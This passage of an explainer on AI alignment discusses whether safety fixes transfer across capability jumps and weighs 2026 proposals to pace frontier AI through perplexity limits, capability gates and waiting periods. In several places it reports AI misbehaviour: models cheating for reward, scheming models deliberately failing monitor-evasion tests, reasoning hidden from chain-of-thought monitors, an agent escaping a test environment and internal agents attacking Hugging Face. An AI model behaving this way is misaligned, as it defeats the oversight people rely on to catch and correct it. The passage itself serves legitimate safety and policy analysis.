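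All this assumes that misaligned AIs will scheme, which is uncertain. The LessWrong question calls scheming "an assumption, not a fact" and compares alignment to car safety, which engineers steadily improve without ever solving completely. If alignment failures mostly produce AIs that cheat on tasks or misunderstand instructions, people will probably survive many failures and learn from them. The cheating that researchers have measured so far is consistent with this, but their tests would not detect successful scheming.

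### What each side would have to show about transfer

Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one essential safety property failing between the strongest system that people can test safely and the first one that could take over, and on that failure being hard to discover in advance. The historical cases show that such failures happen. To justify near-certainty of disaster, Yudkowsky must show that such a failure is very likely with AI, and likely even if people prepare well.

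His critics need to explain what people would learn from gradual progress through weaker AI systems that would make the dangerous one safer. A commenter on his essay illustrated this with the old worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the planned yield, and then one with a fifth, would not show that the full bomb was safe.

Carlsmith suggests a way to gather such evidence. Suppose that an AI must never press a certain button, even though pressing it would help with its tasks, and that developers cannot test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins. They could leave fans of several other football teams out of its training, then test whether it still avoids the button with those fans. If it does, it will probably behave the same way with Dolphins fans. This inference works because fans of different teams are alike in the ways that matter here, but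 a real chance to seize power might differ much more from anything in the tests.

Developers could apply the same idea to generations of AI by taking a fix that works on one model, applying it unchanged to the next, and recording whether it still works. At the 95 percent confidence level, five successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent, and even 20 in a row would be compatible with a rate of up to 14 percent. Smaller steps would help by providing more comparisons. Neither figure would apply to the critical try unless it resembled the earlier steps.

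Some of the fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on larger models, but one of Wen and colleagues' methods did not clearly help a production model, and cheating in Thaman's benchmark rose on harder tasks. So far, whether a fix transfers seems to depend on the fix, so neither side can assume one answer for all of alignment. None of the experiments involved an AI that could have taken over.

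In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that people should learn from AI's successes as well as its failures. If bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence that alignment is difficult, good behaviour in one is evidence that it is easier. This seems right for ordinary generalisation, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence about scheming, because we would expect it whether or not the AI is scheming.

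### Learning that could survive a large jump

A sound theory might allow some lessons to transfer across a large step in capability, even though others fail to transfer across small ones. Physicists could not find out whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere by testing slightly larger bombs, so they calculated, and concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely. Similarly, cryptographers can prove that a method is secure under certain assumptions, and a cleverer attacker does not invalidate the proof. They still have to check that the real system meets those assumptions.

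Alignment has no theory of that quality. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a century in the future that contains all the simple methods that work. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His view implies that enough knowledge could make rapid progress safe. But even with excellent theory, people can still build something with faults, as the loss of the Mars Observer shows.

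Tests might also carry over if developers avoided increasing an AI's abilities and giving it access to dangerous options at the same time. Carlsmith imagines a kind person who has never deceived you. You could give that person an opportunity to kill you and steal your money, or you could first give them an untested drug that greatly increased their intelligence. He considers the person's behavior harder to predict in the second case, and recommends that developers raise an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly again, and only then give it more freedom.

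A developer could still run safe tests after an unexpected jump in capability if its containment was strong enough for the new model. But fewer tests are safe as AI gets more capable. A system that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to, so a large enough jump could leave developers with no useful tests they could run safely.

Another possibility is an alignment method that works over a wide range of abilities. Carlsmith argues that an AI does not need exactly the right values to be safe, as long as it follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. A motive to refuse certain actions could likewise be imperfect and still prevent a catastrophe.

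Carlsmith also points out that alignment does not have to survive an entire intelligence explosion at once. If an AI considers escaping so that it can turn itself into a superintelligence, the weaker AI makes that decision, and if it refuses, that superintelligence never exists. If people want AI to build better AI, each generation has to behave safely and help with the next, but the first does not have to solve every later problem. This makes the task easier but does not remove the critical tries. Carlsmith remains alarmed by the prospect of relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, and wants any such period to be short.

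Gradual gains are therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for learning to work. They are still very valuable in practice because developers have no theory that could replace trial and error. Small steps give developers more chances to discover which lessons transfer, and perhaps to catch an AI that is not yet good at hiding. After an abrupt jump, a good method might still work, but developers would have much less evidence that it would.

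| Capability gains | Transfer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Good | Learning by deployment can work if fixes arrive in time and the total risk from critical tries stays low. |
| Gradual | Poor | Developers become skilled at fixing weak systems but may meet the decisive fault only when it is too late. |
| Abrupt | Good | Existing methods may still work, but developers must rely on theory and contained tests because they have seen no intermediate systems. |
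| Abrupt | Poor | Earlier lessons offer little protection, and survival depends on containment or on the failure being recoverable. |

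## Limiting the size of each step by agreement

If developers cannot count on capability to rise gradually, they can try to make it rise gradually. OpenAI and DeepMind had treated gradual progress mainly as a forecast. In 2026 it also became a policy goal, and the heads of the leading companies began to propose ways to enforce it.

### From forecast to policy

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They left open when those tools should be used. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes their reasoning, which was that the leading companies think they could be close to automating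 AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as urging Washington to back an international framework that could throttle AI development.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on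 preventing risks can keep up. In effect, he wanted a slower pace so that models would gain less between corrections, because he did not expect faster safety work to be enough.

Chan, Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and their co-authors asked policymakers to develop ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion. One way to do this is to set a ceiling on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Suppose that fixes usually keep working until the frontier has moved by 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the slowest important fix takes eight weeks, the ceiling should be 13 points a year, close to the recent pace of 14. If it takes six months, the ceiling should be 4 points a year. A ceiling's weakness is that it lets capabilities keep rising on schedule even when a fix is late. The alternative is a gate, a capability level that nobody may pass until the safeguards are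 ready.

### The proposal of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it has enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

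They aim to do more than protect the correction cycle. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Learning from failures would not remove that problem, so some limits might have to stay even after every known fault was fixed.

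A gate suits the correction cycle better than a yearly ceiling in one respect, because it stays shut until the problem is fixed. But the distance between gates determines how large a step can be. If the first two gates were 15 points apart on the Epoch index, a company could go from just below the first to just below the second with a single model, within the rules. Gates therefore have to be close together or come with a separate limit on the size of each step.

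Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. OpenAI similarly wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

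### What perplexity measures

As a shared yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model works through a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next. If these were p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

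If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of these probabilities is 0.01, and the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 would have a perplexity of about 2.2. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.15 for the first model and 0.79 for the second.

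Pachocki argued for this measure eight days before the proposal, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity tracks pretraining directly. A developer can also measure it before the later stages of training turn the model into a useful agent, so a limit could apply before anyone uses the model.

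Some evidence links perplexity to the danger OpenAI wants its first threshold to track. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study that Pachocki helped to supervise, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning gets less information if the model can do the hard part silently. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

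Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for loss on code that its models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls by about 0.024 in one eight-week correction cycle, slightly more than it used to fall in a year.

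The bend may not be entirely real. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that Ord suspects it is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. An international limit would need a more reliable measurement.

### Stronger models at the same loss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

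His best evidence for the first objection comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

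A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, and it hardly shows up in the loss. A limit on loss would therefore not have slowed the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest jump in AI capability of recent years. Mowshowitz makes the same point over a longer period, noting that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite almost three years of progress between them.

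Limiting training compute instead would also miss some gains, because a better algorithm can improve a model without extra chips. Perplexity would at least reflect that improvement. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, relays a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. Outsiders had generally guessed higher.

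The objection about gaming is easy to see from the formula. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to some tokens that really occur, so the product is zero and the perplexity is infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. A subtler version would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer made a model give a probability of one in a million, instead of one half, to one token in every hundred. The loss would rise by

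(ln 0.5 − ln 0.000001) / 100 ≈ 0.13,

which would hide about ten months of OpenAI's progress at the recent rate, assuming that its figures use natural logarithms. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out abilities it had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think they would probably catch the egregious cases. They are less sure about honest ambiguities, such as a company that changes how it divides text into tokens or trains its models to predict several tokens at once.

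Kaplan is right to worry about the third objection. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to cheat for reward. Wang and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, which would also make monitoring less reliable. A limit meant to keep models easy to monitor could therefore have the opposite effect.

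These objections count heavily against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He had also already listed progress outside pretraining as one of four problems with his idea. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the proposal is incomplete but would still help. Pretraining is improving quickly again, so a limit on it would slow progress more now than it would have in 2024. Their main doubt is that further training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems without crossing the limit. They also worry that unused algorithms would accumulate, a software version of the overhang that a pause can create, and would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

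Kaplan wants three measurements in place of one: a capability score taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These suit the correction cycle better. The capability score would have shown the jump to reasoning models. Developers could see from the estimate of research speed that the same eight weeks were about to contain more progress. The evasion tests come closest to measuring a dangerous ability, but they are the easiest for a scheming model to fail on purpose. None of the three can be taken until a model exists, whereas loss can be used to forecast a model's strength once pretraining is done. That is a reason to keep loss as an early warning, even if it should not be the limit.

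### Two weeks, or sixty to ninety days

A limit helps the correction cycle only if it leaves time to find faults, repair them and test the repairs. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also appeared on 30 November, focuses on time instead of capability. It outlines legislation with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

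Fourteen days is a quarter of an eight-week correction cycle, but it would be enough for some repairs. Claude Sonnet 5 did most of the work of aligning an early version of a slightly stronger model in about 60 hours, and five rounds of that length would fit into two weeks. Anthropic's rule covers only capabilities research, so the new model could also help with safety research during that time. Two weeks is still too short to catch faults that appear only after weeks of observation, and OpenAI watched its repaired long-running model for longer than that.

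Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the race toward self-improving AI to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down a little does not help and the driver has to stop. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Waiting two weeks after each would add only 12 weeks. For legislation, Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that relays Reuters. Over six generations that would add 12 to 18 months, and each wait would be long enough for an eight-week repair.

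As long as companies obey it, any fixed wait prevents an intelligence explosion in Ord's sense, which requires the time between generations to keep shrinking. Häggström's arithmetic leaves out this effect. If every model has to wait 14 days before it can help to build the next, there can be at most 26 such generations a year, and with a wait of 90 days there can be at most four. However, the rule does not limit how much stronger each generation is, so four generations a year could still mean four very large steps. The correction cycle therefore needs both a waiting period and a limit on capability.

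### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that does not, and may do little to slow the most advanced AI development. Signatories of the July statement acknowledged this, and Axios compared their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. After one of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

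An agreement changes this calculation only if cheating is likely to cost more than it gains. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly crossing a limit, auditors would catch it with probability q, and the penalty would be P. Cheating pays whenever

G > q × P.

If a company would gain $1 billion by breaking the agreement and auditors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed $10 billion. OpenAI's proposal gives no value for either the detection rate, q, or the penalty, P. Amodei's plan does more to raise q, because it calls for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to work with some. Larsen and colleagues likewise support a perplexity limit only if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think such a body could fairly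 easily build a shared set of test data and use it to compare companies directly.

Governments could impose penalties on companies at home, but would find it harder to bind a rival abroad. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours coordinating with China on safety and keeping export controls on chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the US should attempt more through diplomacy. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

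They disagree mostly about how long the slowest fixes will take. The United States could slow down alone without losing its lead if careful developers can repair the important faults in a few months. But if alignment takes years, an agreement would have to include China to provide enough time.

### Models that stay inside the company

Companies use their strongest systems internally first. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November, which has lower perplexity than any model OpenAI has released.

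A limit that applied only to public releases would miss these systems and give companies a reason to keep more of them private. This gap would be serious because internal models help build their successors. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. They find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this use of AI or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Among other things, they recommend that companies disclose how they decide to extend a model's internal use, how they oversee it, and what incidents it causes. One advantage of a limit on training is that it would apply whether or not a company released the model.

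Withholding models also limits what everyone else can learn. If developers keep their strongest models private, outsiders can find faults only in weaker ones, and those findings may not apply to the stronger models. Schools, courts and security teams likewise adapt to the models that are public.

A company can withhold models without making the public's next step larger if it delays every release by the same amount. Suppose it finishes a new model every two months, each about 2.3 points better on the Epoch index, or 14 points a year. If it releases every model six months late, the public still sees steps of 2.3 points. If it releases only one model a year, its staff see six small steps while the public sees a single step of 14 points. The public's step also gets larger if the delay grows for a while and then suddenly shrinks, as it might when a company holds back several models for safety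 reasons and then decides that its safeguards are good enough.

The case for withholding a model from the public is still strong. OpenAI found and fixed the faults of its long-running model during limited internal use, when it could pause every copy at once. Releasing the model publicly would have given those faults many more chances to cause harm. A six-month delay can also help outsiders if the company tells them what is coming. Software companies could fix the weaknesses that a new model is good at finding before criminals had access to it, and legislators could act on test results instead of waiting until people are harmed.

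Secrecy would waste that time. Keeping a model internal also doesn't necessarily contain it, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents showed. The safest way to withhold a model would be to restrict what it can do inside the company as well, let outside evaluators study it there, and publish what they find. Society would then have some warning of the next release, though evaluators are few and would probably miss some of what millions of users would discover. The company could still release the model in stages, starting with people whose job is to defend against misuse.
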